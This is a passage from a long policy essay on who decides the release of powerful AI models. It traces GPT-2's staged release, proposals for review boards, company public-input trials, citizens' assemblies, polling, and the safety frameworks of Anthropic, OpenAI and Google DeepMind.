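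Their results were mixed. Cornell's readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version and 6.07 for the one before that. OpenAI treated the small increase over the previous version as a reason to release the full model. But Middlebury's researchers showed that, with further training, GPT-2 could write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, although the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. OpenAI had named the factors it would consider but not how bad a result would have to be to stop the release, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had passed.

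The company also reported no strong evidence of misuse. This was somewhat reassuring, but it cannot show that the delay prevented harm, because the model may have been less useful to criminals than OpenAI had feared.

### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing science. Mark Riedl, also quoted there, called the affair a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because secrecy made the work look more important and prevented others from checking it. Zachary Lipton argued this at length in a blog post reproduced by Zeus News. He thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two, so withholding it achieved nothing. The big news stories had appeared at the same moment as the announcement, which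 suggested a planned campaign.

Lipton acknowledged that the company might also have been sincerely worried. An article in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people would misuse their models.

The day after OpenAI announced that it would delay releasing GPT-2, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that reproducing the model would cost up to about $100,000. He expected a delay of at least a couple of months, which would give people time to prepare. But he thought the most dangerous user was a foreign government, which could easily afford this, while small organisations that wanted to study defences could not. He did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

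His estimate proved fairly accurate. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, he reasoned that even a poor copy might help someone make a better one. Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues published the weights of their replica in *OpenGPT-2* so that others could build on it. The computing cost about $50,000, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

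Several groups could have published, most held back, and the one most willing to publish decided for all of them. This fits the unilateralist's curse, except that publishing does not seem to have been harmful. Vanya Cohen of the Brown team told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Cohen said the best tools for detecting such text were the models that generated it. By November other developers had released larger models than GPT-2, but OpenAI finished its plan to give later developers an example of a complete staged release.

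Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had defended the staged release of GPT-2 by arguing that the field needed precedents if it would one day have to handle high-stakes research. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release did little good for a model that was so easy to copy but might set a useful example. She was probably right on both points. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also staged the release of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. How long a stage should last is still unsettled. Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's study, later wrote that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

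### When publication helps attackers

OpenAI had borrowed the idea of responsible disclosure from computer security, and its critics also drew on that field. Aaron Gokaslan, Cohen's partner at Brown, pointed out that security researchers often waited only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI had waited several. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought that neither side should take the comparison with computer security for granted.

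They proposed weighing how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little from knowledge they would have discovered anyway or cannot use. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use a published model but unable to build one. A paper mainly helps experts, while published weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. Defenders gain from learning something new only if an effective defence exists and people can adopt it at a reasonable cost.

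By this test, publishing a software flaw often helps security, because a vendor can fix it within weeks and send the patch over the internet. Many uses of AI instead exploit social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection can help, but when Grover's developers used their detector to filter its articles, the ones that passed were harder to detect. Screening telephone calls would require surveillance and would flag innocent conversations.

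Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only the effects on security, not the other benefits of open science. They were also optimistic about patches, which many users install late. The difference between AI research and software flaws is smaller for a model that finds such flaws, because defenders can fix the flaws it finds, though they may not keep up.

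They also rejected the popular argument that researchers may as well publish because someone else soon will. They said researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Under this rule, a laboratory can't excuse itself by pointing to the others. But a laboratory that follows the rule alone gives up the benefits of publishing without preventing the harm, so the rule needs some way of getting others to follow it.

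### Proposals for outside reviewers

OpenAI had picked its own partners. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), researchers at Stanford University warned that a developer invites charges of favouritism and of managing its public image when it chooses the early users of a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. They also warned that auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

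The Stanford researchers suggested that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, choose a model's early users from a wide range of disciplines and sectors. They did not say who would sit on the board or who would appoint its members. They wanted auditors to be able to query the model through an online interface, examine some of its internal calculations and see its training data. The developer would still decide whether to release the model more widely, and nothing would oblige a developer to accept a board.

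One difficulty is security. Solaiman and colleagues had warned that every additional partner makes a leak or theft more likely, and a board that would not suffer the consequences of a leak might admit too many people. Developers continued to choose their own early users. The closest thing to the Stanford proposal came in 2026, when Executive Order 14409 gave the US government a role in selecting trusted partners.

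By May 2022 developers had gone in different directions. Meta and the research group EleutherAI favoured broadly open release. OpenAI let the public use its models only through an online interface, Microsoft gave selected academics similar access, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, thought it a mistake for each company to set its policy alone. They proposed a review board with members from universities, industry and civil society. Developers would have seats but would not dominate, since the public would distrust a board they controlled, while a board without them might achieve little. It would work as follows:

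1. A developer announces which models it will share and what research it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages. It explains the purpose of the work, the kind of access needed, the possible harms and how to limit them.
3. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, judge the proposal and may question the researcher.
4. The board recommends that the developer approve, reject or defer it.
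5. The developer decides. If it departs from the recommendation, the wider community learns that it did.

The reviewers would therefore see a research plan and could discuss it with the developer, but they would have no right to inspect the model. Liang and colleagues hoped that many specific decisions would lead to shared norms, which a general argument about openness might not. The board could apply pressure only through publicity. This might work on a company that cares about its standing among researchers, but much less on one that expects to earn a great deal from a launch. The board would also have no say over launches, because the proposal covered only access for outside researchers and excluded products.

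Structured access, in which the developer keeps control of the model while others use it, became much more common, probably because developers gave up so little by adopting it. Sastry (2021), in *Beyond "Release" vs. "Not Release"*, had argued that there were many options between publishing a model and keeping it secret. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, set out the principle behind one group of these options, which is that the developer must restrict what users can do and also stop them from getting around the restrictions by altering or copying the model. The developer sets the terms alone, without a board, and users see only what it allows.

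Structured access is effective for control but less so for scrutiny. Liang and colleagues noted that some research, such as developing new ways to retrain a model, requires the weights, though a developer could let outsiders work with them on its own machines. Without standard rules for granting access, the developer also chooses who can scrutinise its model. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) describes access programmes for researchers in universities, government and civil society, and warns that they could deepen existing inequalities between institutions. It recommends standard access rules, perhaps set in the United States by the National AI Research Resource, a public programme that supplies researchers with computing power.

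### Designing a company ethics board

A company can also set up its own ethics board. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) identified five choices the company would have to make: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, resources, and how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company. The board could oversee releases by writing the company's release policy, reviewing the risks of a particular model or commissioning an outside review. It might also have the power to delay or veto a launch.

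An internal board, made up of employees, can more easily learn what is happening in the company, but managers can dissolve it and its members may suffer for opposing them. An external board is more independent but has less access to information. A contract can make its decisions binding, though a company that ignored them would face at worst a claim for breach. Schuett and colleagues recommended members with technical, ethical and legal expertise and varied backgrounds. They also warned that a board that requires too large a majority or quorum may be unable to decide anything, which is a milder form of the veto problem.

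In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board appeared to be the only review board whose decisions were binding. Its 22 part-time members ruled on Facebook and Instagram posts, not AI models. Other boards had failed. Google closed an eight-member advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some members. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of a board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Board members can embarrass a company by resigning publicly, but they can use that threat only once or twice.

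Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to oppose a board that could overrule them. They also worried that other teams might rely on the board and check risks less carefully themselves. Companies did adopt weaker versions of such a board. Microsoft had a committee that advised its leadership, and an internal committee at DeepMind helped decide how to release AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has more power over releases, came later.

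Competition also made restraint harder. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

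## The case for a public voice and the trials of public input, 2023 to 2026

Google could change how much risk it was willing to take without asking anyone who would bear it. From 2023, political theorists and AI researchers argued that the public should have a say in such decisions, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta began asking ordinary people for their opinions. The companies asked how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to release one.

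### Wider use and wider control

Many AI companies say they are "democratising" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, identified four meanings of the word: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, sharing its profits, and giving more people control over decisions about it. Wider use and wider control are easy to confuse. Stability AI, whose motto was "AI by the people, for the people", published its image model so that anyone could run and alter it, but the decision to publish belonged to the company.

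A public with real control might choose to limit who can use a model. Seger and colleagues gave the example of a model that discovers drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running one, but anyone who had it could use it to look for new poisons. Citizens could reasonably decide to let only a few licensed researchers use the model and to share the resulting medicines widely. This reasoning applies less well to a model that finds software flaws, because many more people have a legitimate use for it.

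Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that publishing model weights reduces the control a few large companies have over AI. But nobody can recall the weights once they are published, so a government could not limit their use later, even if the public wanted it to. Seger and colleagues listed democratic oversight of AI among the less risky ways to get some of the benefits people hope for from open release.

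### Three arguments for a public voice

The simplest argument for a public voice is that people whom a decision may seriously harm should have a say in it. A model that writes working attacks may harm hospital patients and bank customers who have never used it, so they should have a say in its release. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* gives a more modest version of this principle, that people affected by a policy have a right to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it.

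One objection is that almost everyone is exposed to almost every new technology, yet nobody expects a public vote on each new aircraft, because people elect governments that appoint regulators. This is a good answer where a regulator exists, but no American agency had the power to license frontier models in these years, and American elections give no voice to a patient in Kenya. Still, some supporters want more than the argument justifies. It is a reason to hear the people at risk, but it does not show that they should have a veto. It also applies to people who would lose something if the developer withheld the model.

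A second argument is that deciding how much danger to accept in return for a benefit requires a value judgement, and knowing how to build or test a model gives nobody special authority to make it. So developers and testers should not decide alone.

At present, AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so somebody at the company has to decide what those words mean when a model is ready to launch.

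Ziosi and colleagues say that affected members of the public should help determine what level of risk is acceptable. But they name only company teams, researchers and risk specialists when they discuss how a company should weigh competing aims in a deployment decision. Under this division, the public would help write the criteria that experts apply.

The strongest objection to the argument from values is that the public is not competent to make these judgements, because values and facts are hard to separate. Someone who hears that a model raises the chance of a major attack by one per cent cannot judge whether that is acceptable without some idea of how testers reached the figure and how wrong it could be. The Cambridge board of 1976 is the best evidence that lay people can learn enough, but its task was much narrower.

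Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, answers the competence objection by dividing the work between citizens and specialists. A citizens' assembly would say in advance what society values and how much risk it will bear. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, and an assembly would afterwards review whether institutions had kept within the limits. This largely meets the objection, but the specialists who apply a limit also have to interpret it, and a rule as broad as one against "serious danger to hospitals" would leave them almost as free as before.

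The third argument is that developers have a conflict of interest. They earn money from releases, so they should not be the only ones deciding on them. Weak internal checks strengthen this argument. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors. They also found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

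However, a conflict of interest calls only for an independent judge. A regulator or a panel of outside experts would also be independent, and probably better informed than the public. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, offers a partial reply. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company or government if the AI companies both hire them and define the thresholds they apply. A regulator could appoint the evaluators instead, but someone would still have to choose the thresholds, which is again a value judgement. The argument from conflict of interest therefore justifies a role for the public only when combined with the argument from values.

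### Speed, secrecy and capture

People who accept these arguments may still doubt that a public process could work in practice. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes a citizens' assembly, the largest kind of mini-public, as about 100 people who deliberate for about 20 days. Organisers usually spread those days over several months. Fable 5 launched publicly about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so an assembly that started at the announcement would probably have finished after the launch.

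Supporters of assemblies have two replies. Xiyue suggests that an assembly set the limits of emergency action beforehand, so that officials can act quickly inside them. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a public process in three layers that run at different speeds:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should and should not do, and produce a draft within months.
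2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems moderating.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies take up the main issues, and a global assembly confirms, amends or replaces the earlier results.

The fast layer is the least trustworthy. Landemore admits that chatbots are not neutral summarisers and that the companies running them have an interest in the result. The essay cites The Economist's comparison of 25 AI models with a values survey covering 88 countries, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Both replies also work better for general rules than for a particular launch. To influence a launch, the public has to speak before the company has a finished model.

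Secrecy is a harder problem. The evidence on a dangerous model may include working attacks on unpatched software, and Xiyue concedes that giving such material to an assembly could be hazardous. An assembly that only sets limits could work from a summary, but whoever wrote the summary would have a good deal of influence over the result. Another option is to vet a few lay members and show them everything. The 1996 cryptography committee had members with security clearances, but they were not chosen by lot, so its success is weak evidence on whether this would work for ordinary citizens. Vetting would also exclude some of the people chosen and make the group less representative of the population.

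Organised groups can capture a process that anyone may join. A single group gathered many of the comments on the Clipper chip, for example. Choosing participants by lot largely prevents this, since no group can send its own people, but the organisers still pick the question, the speakers and the briefing papers. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) puts the usual acceptance rate for invitations at 8 to 13 per cent. Organisers can balance the group by age or sex, but they can't easily correct for the absence of people unwilling to give up several weekends to discuss policy.

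A more basic criticism of mini-publics comes from an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, which argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates on these temporary gatherings and neglects lasting democratic publics. Lasting groups such as trade unions and patients' associations can object if a company ignores their advice on an AI release, which a panel can't do once it has disbanded.

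The last objection is that consultation may change nothing. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam studied government projects in the United States and Singapore and found that online participation platforms can attract plenty of activity without giving participants real influence. The trials that AI companies ran after 2023 are the best test of whether this objection holds for AI.

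### What the companies asked

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in making decisions about AI democratically. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". But the programme covered only how models behave. Its sample questions included whether a chatbot should give medical advice and how it should describe the views of public figures. OpenAI explained that it could test a rule about behaviour by comparing two versions of a model. It did not intend the results to be binding.

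Each team had to involve at least 500 people and report by 20 October, about three months after the winners were due to be chosen. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which skewed the answers. Many found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single consultation may not capture lasting views.

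Other results were more encouraging. A team called Collective Dialogues looked for rules that opposing groups could accept. Every guideline it produced with American participants had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccines. OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to use public input to shape how its models behave. Landemore, who had advised the grant programme, wrote in 2026 that the programme had never come close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

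Anthropic ran its own trial in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. The invitation to the public read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they turned the replies into a trained model:

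1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data.
2. They supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.
3. Each participant voted on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, and could then add more. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
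4. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
5. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by how well both groups liked it.
6. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, and reworded them as training instructions.

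The score in the fifth step is the share of one group that agrees with a statement multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The cut-off was about 0.72. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes. A statement that 99 per cent of the larger group but only 60 per cent of the smaller one supports scores 0.59 and fails, although about 85 per cent of all participants support it. The method therefore gives a sizeable minority something close to a veto. This is sensible for writing principles that many people can accept. In a release decision, it would make approval harder, so its fairness would depend on whether the question was "should the company release this?" or "should the company withhold this?"

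Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested, and the two models did about equally well on language and mathematics. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's emphasized objectivity and access for disabled people more. The researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. Still, the trial is good evidence that ordinary people can supply usable rules without making a model less capable.

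The trial also shows how much the organisers controlled. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. This was reasonable for a trial about training, but it meant that participants could influence only what the researchers could change through training.

Anthropic later added one principle from the trial, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with suggestions from the model and a few outside experts, and the company did not consult the public.

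Meta paid for more discussion than the other two companies. Its October 2023 forum asked 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States what principles should guide chatbots (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). The forum used Deliberative Polling, in which organisers poll a representative sample, let its members talk in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again.

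*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) reports that opinions moved by as much as 20.5 per cent on some questions. After the discussions, most participants accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to one. About 60 per cent had used ChatGPT before. Those who had not were generally more cautious, but the two groups usually moved closer together (full report, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). They may have learned from each other or felt pressure to agree, and two polls can't show which of these happened.

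Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, said only that the findings "can help plan for future work". In October 2024, Meta held another forum, where roughly 1,000 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents, including how much an agent should remember about its user and adapt to them. This time Meta promised to publish more about what it did with the results, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

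Neither forum discussed Meta's most consequential choice, to publish its models' weights. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, three months before it asked the first forum how friendly a chatbot should be.

OpenAI's second trial, in 2025, had the most direct effect on company policy. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

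OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with the help of AI. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Changes to the highest-ranking rules were less likely to be adopted. The researchers did not take the final wording back to the participants, and they warned that people had judged individual answers without considering wider effects such as mass political persuasion. The 80 per cent figure also depends on one AI model's reading of a document that leaves a lot open to interpretation. Even so, members of the public changed the text of the rules, which is more than most consultations achieve.

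In all these trials the company chose the question and kept the final decision. Participants voted, but only on advice that the company could ignore, so this was consultation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) called the Meta and Anthropic trials initial steps and proposed levels for judging how democratic such a process has become.

Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) extended consultation to anyone who wrote in. One of its example questions was "Who decides the rules for AI?" The company promised to report publicly on what it did in response and where it fell short. Such a promise makes it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing, but it gives contributors no control over the outcome.

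### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Universities have organised panels that did not depend on an AI company. In November 2025, the Swiss university EPFL and researchers from the University of Geneva held an assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that the residents produced 20 proposals for responsible AI governance. According to the EPFL AI Center, the organisers started with 7,000 addresses that the national statistics office drew at random, and a survey of 734 residents measured opinion before the assembly met. The assembly considered AI in general and had no authority over any developer.

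In Britain, a group of people with a professional or civic interest in AI recommended that the government set up a standing citizens' assembly on the subject, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* (2026). A standing assembly would address the objection that panels disband too soon. It could also respond faster, since its members would not need to learn the basics each time. But they might gradually become insiders and less representative of the public.

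### Public comment on AI rules

Governments asked the public about release more directly than companies did. In February 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, requested comments on the risks and benefits of open weights for a study President Biden had ordered. It allowed about a month for replies and received more than 300. In July it advised against restricting open weights for the time being, and recommended that the government gather evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. Commenters therefore had a chance to influence policy on a kind of release that can't be reversed. But as with Clipper, they were self-selected, and companies and campaigners could write longer and better-informed comments than most citizens.

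In Europe, the Commission's AI Office ran a longer process to draft a code of practice that sets out duties for developers of the most capable models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. About 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed in July. Participants could see from each new draft whether the experts had listened. But model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, which gave them more access than other participants.

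In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on governing generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) names 24 reviewers of its March 2025 draft, most of them at universities. The group then invited wider feedback. The final version, published in June, recommended more openness, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm, and took no position on any bill. It also included a summary of the comments and the changes made in response, so anyone who disagreed could check how the group had dealt with the criticism. However, a shop assistant or a nurse was unlikely to hear of the feedback form.

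### Who the public thinks should decide

Opinion polls reach people who would never answer a consultation. The largest recent one is the Anthropic Public Record, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans online in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports the share who trusted each institution to make decisions about how AI is developed and used:

| Institution | Share who trust it |
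|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

In the same survey, 71 per cent said the government should be involved in the development and regulation of AI. Many people evidently want the government to act but do not much trust it to decide. That would make sense if they see it mainly as a check on companies they trust even less. The preference for experts also complicates the case for a public voice, because the public, if given the power to decide, might hand much of it to specialists. But none of the five institutions had the trust of a majority, so experts could not assume that the public had chosen them to decide.

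Bias in favour of AI companies seems unlikely, even though one commissioned the survey, because the results are unflattering to them. A bigger problem is that Anthropic printed the exact text of two questions about AI at work but only paraphrased those about trust and government. In one place it describes the 71 per cent as supporting a government role in "regulating AI", and in another as supporting involvement in its "development and regulation", which could include funding AI. The published results don't cover who should decide whether to release a dangerous model. Asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47 per cent of respondents put holding companies legally liable for harm among their top three answers, and 29 per cent included independent watchdogs with real power.

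General attitudes are less one-sided than the figures on trust. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 31 per cent said they were "worried" about generative AI and 17 per cent "pessimistic", while 27 per cent were "optimistic" and 11 per cent "excited". A company could cite these figures as evidence of either public approval or public alarm. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that demand for regulation has surged but that polls give only a broad idea of what kind people would accept.

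This vagueness matters for the boldest demand for a public voice in these years. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. The signatories called for a ban on developing it until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely.

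The second condition would give the public something close to a veto over building the system, which would come earlier than a veto over releasing it. But the signatories did not specify how to measure public buy-in. A poll, a referendum and a citizens' assembly could easily give different answers, so whoever chose the method would have some control over whether development went ahead.

The methods tried or proposed so far differ in speed and in how much hazardous detail they could handle. Hardly anyone has tested them with secret material, so the entries on secrecy are judgements based on how each method works.

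| Method | Time needed | Secrecy possible | Power granted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | About six weeks of interviews for the Anthropic Public Record | Almost none | Informs the decision-maker |
| Online voting on statements | Probably weeks | Almost none | Advice on model behaviour; one principle reached Claude's constitution |
| Ranking of sample answers | Probably weeks | Little | Advice on model behaviour; some changes to OpenAI's Model Spec |
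| Deliberative poll | Usually a few days of discussion after longer preparation | Little | Advice on model behaviour |
| Public comment | One month for replies and five in all for the US study of open weights | None | Advice on release policy |
| Expert report with feedback | Nine months in California | Some while drafting | Advice to lawmakers |
| Citizens' assembly | About 20 days of meetings, usually over several months | Some, if members agree to confidentiality | Advice on AI policy in general |
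| Small local board, as in Cambridge | Five months | Some | Advice that the city council largely turned into law |
| Standing lay panel with security clearances | Months to set up, then perhaps days | High | None; untried for AI releases |

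## Outside experts and regulators enter company release decisions, 2023 to early 2026

While AI companies asked the public how chatbots should behave, they let a much smaller group of specialists test dangerous models before launch. They also began to write safety frameworks describing how they made release decisions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by late 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, calls the frameworks a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

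### How three companies decide

Anthropic at first promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now commits only to measures it expects to take whatever its rivals do, and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry.

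Its main document on risk is the Risk Report, which it prepares in four steps:

1. Staff specialists assess the models in public use, and some that only employees use, and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.
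4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of the board.

The board and the Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards. But both must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the danger anyway. A second opinion is sensible here, since every developer could use that argument to excuse itself.

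Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each launch. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployments, and the company publishes a separate analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. The policy's four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. They do not cover finding and exploiting software flaws, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

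Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company, receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, by which time the executives have already decided. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, but it expects this to come through industry-wide regulation.

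OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks. The highest of three tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Staff first run quick tests that serve as proxies for dangerous capabilities, and can then turn to slower evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model or an outside evaluation. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and the safeguards and recommends whether to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, top management can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

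Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened that committee by obtaining commitments about the company's safety decisions, but they did not take a veto over releases themselves. Delaware's published terms allow the committee to halt a release even if the company's own framework would permit it. Not For Private Gain describes this as the narrow area in which the nonprofit kept total control.

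OpenAI's procedure is still changing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its model Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for each stage, from research through staff use to public release.

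Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. Staff test for early signs that a model is approaching one of these levels. If it reaches one, they write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before general release. The company aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious, unresolved risk to the public.

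| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Staff, with some outside evaluators | Staff, with some outside evaluators | Staff, with some outside evaluators |
| Who recommends | Staff who draft and criticise the report | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who signs | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Top management | Internal governance body |
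| Who can overrule | The board; the Trust too when the case depends on rivals' risks | Safety and Security Committee | Google's senior management |

Outside evaluators appear only in the first row. A trustee or part-time director may bring an independent view but holds a position in the company's own structure.

### How the frameworks scored

In an evaluation published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They made 780 judgements, one for each company on each criterion, and each included a score, a supporting quotation, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

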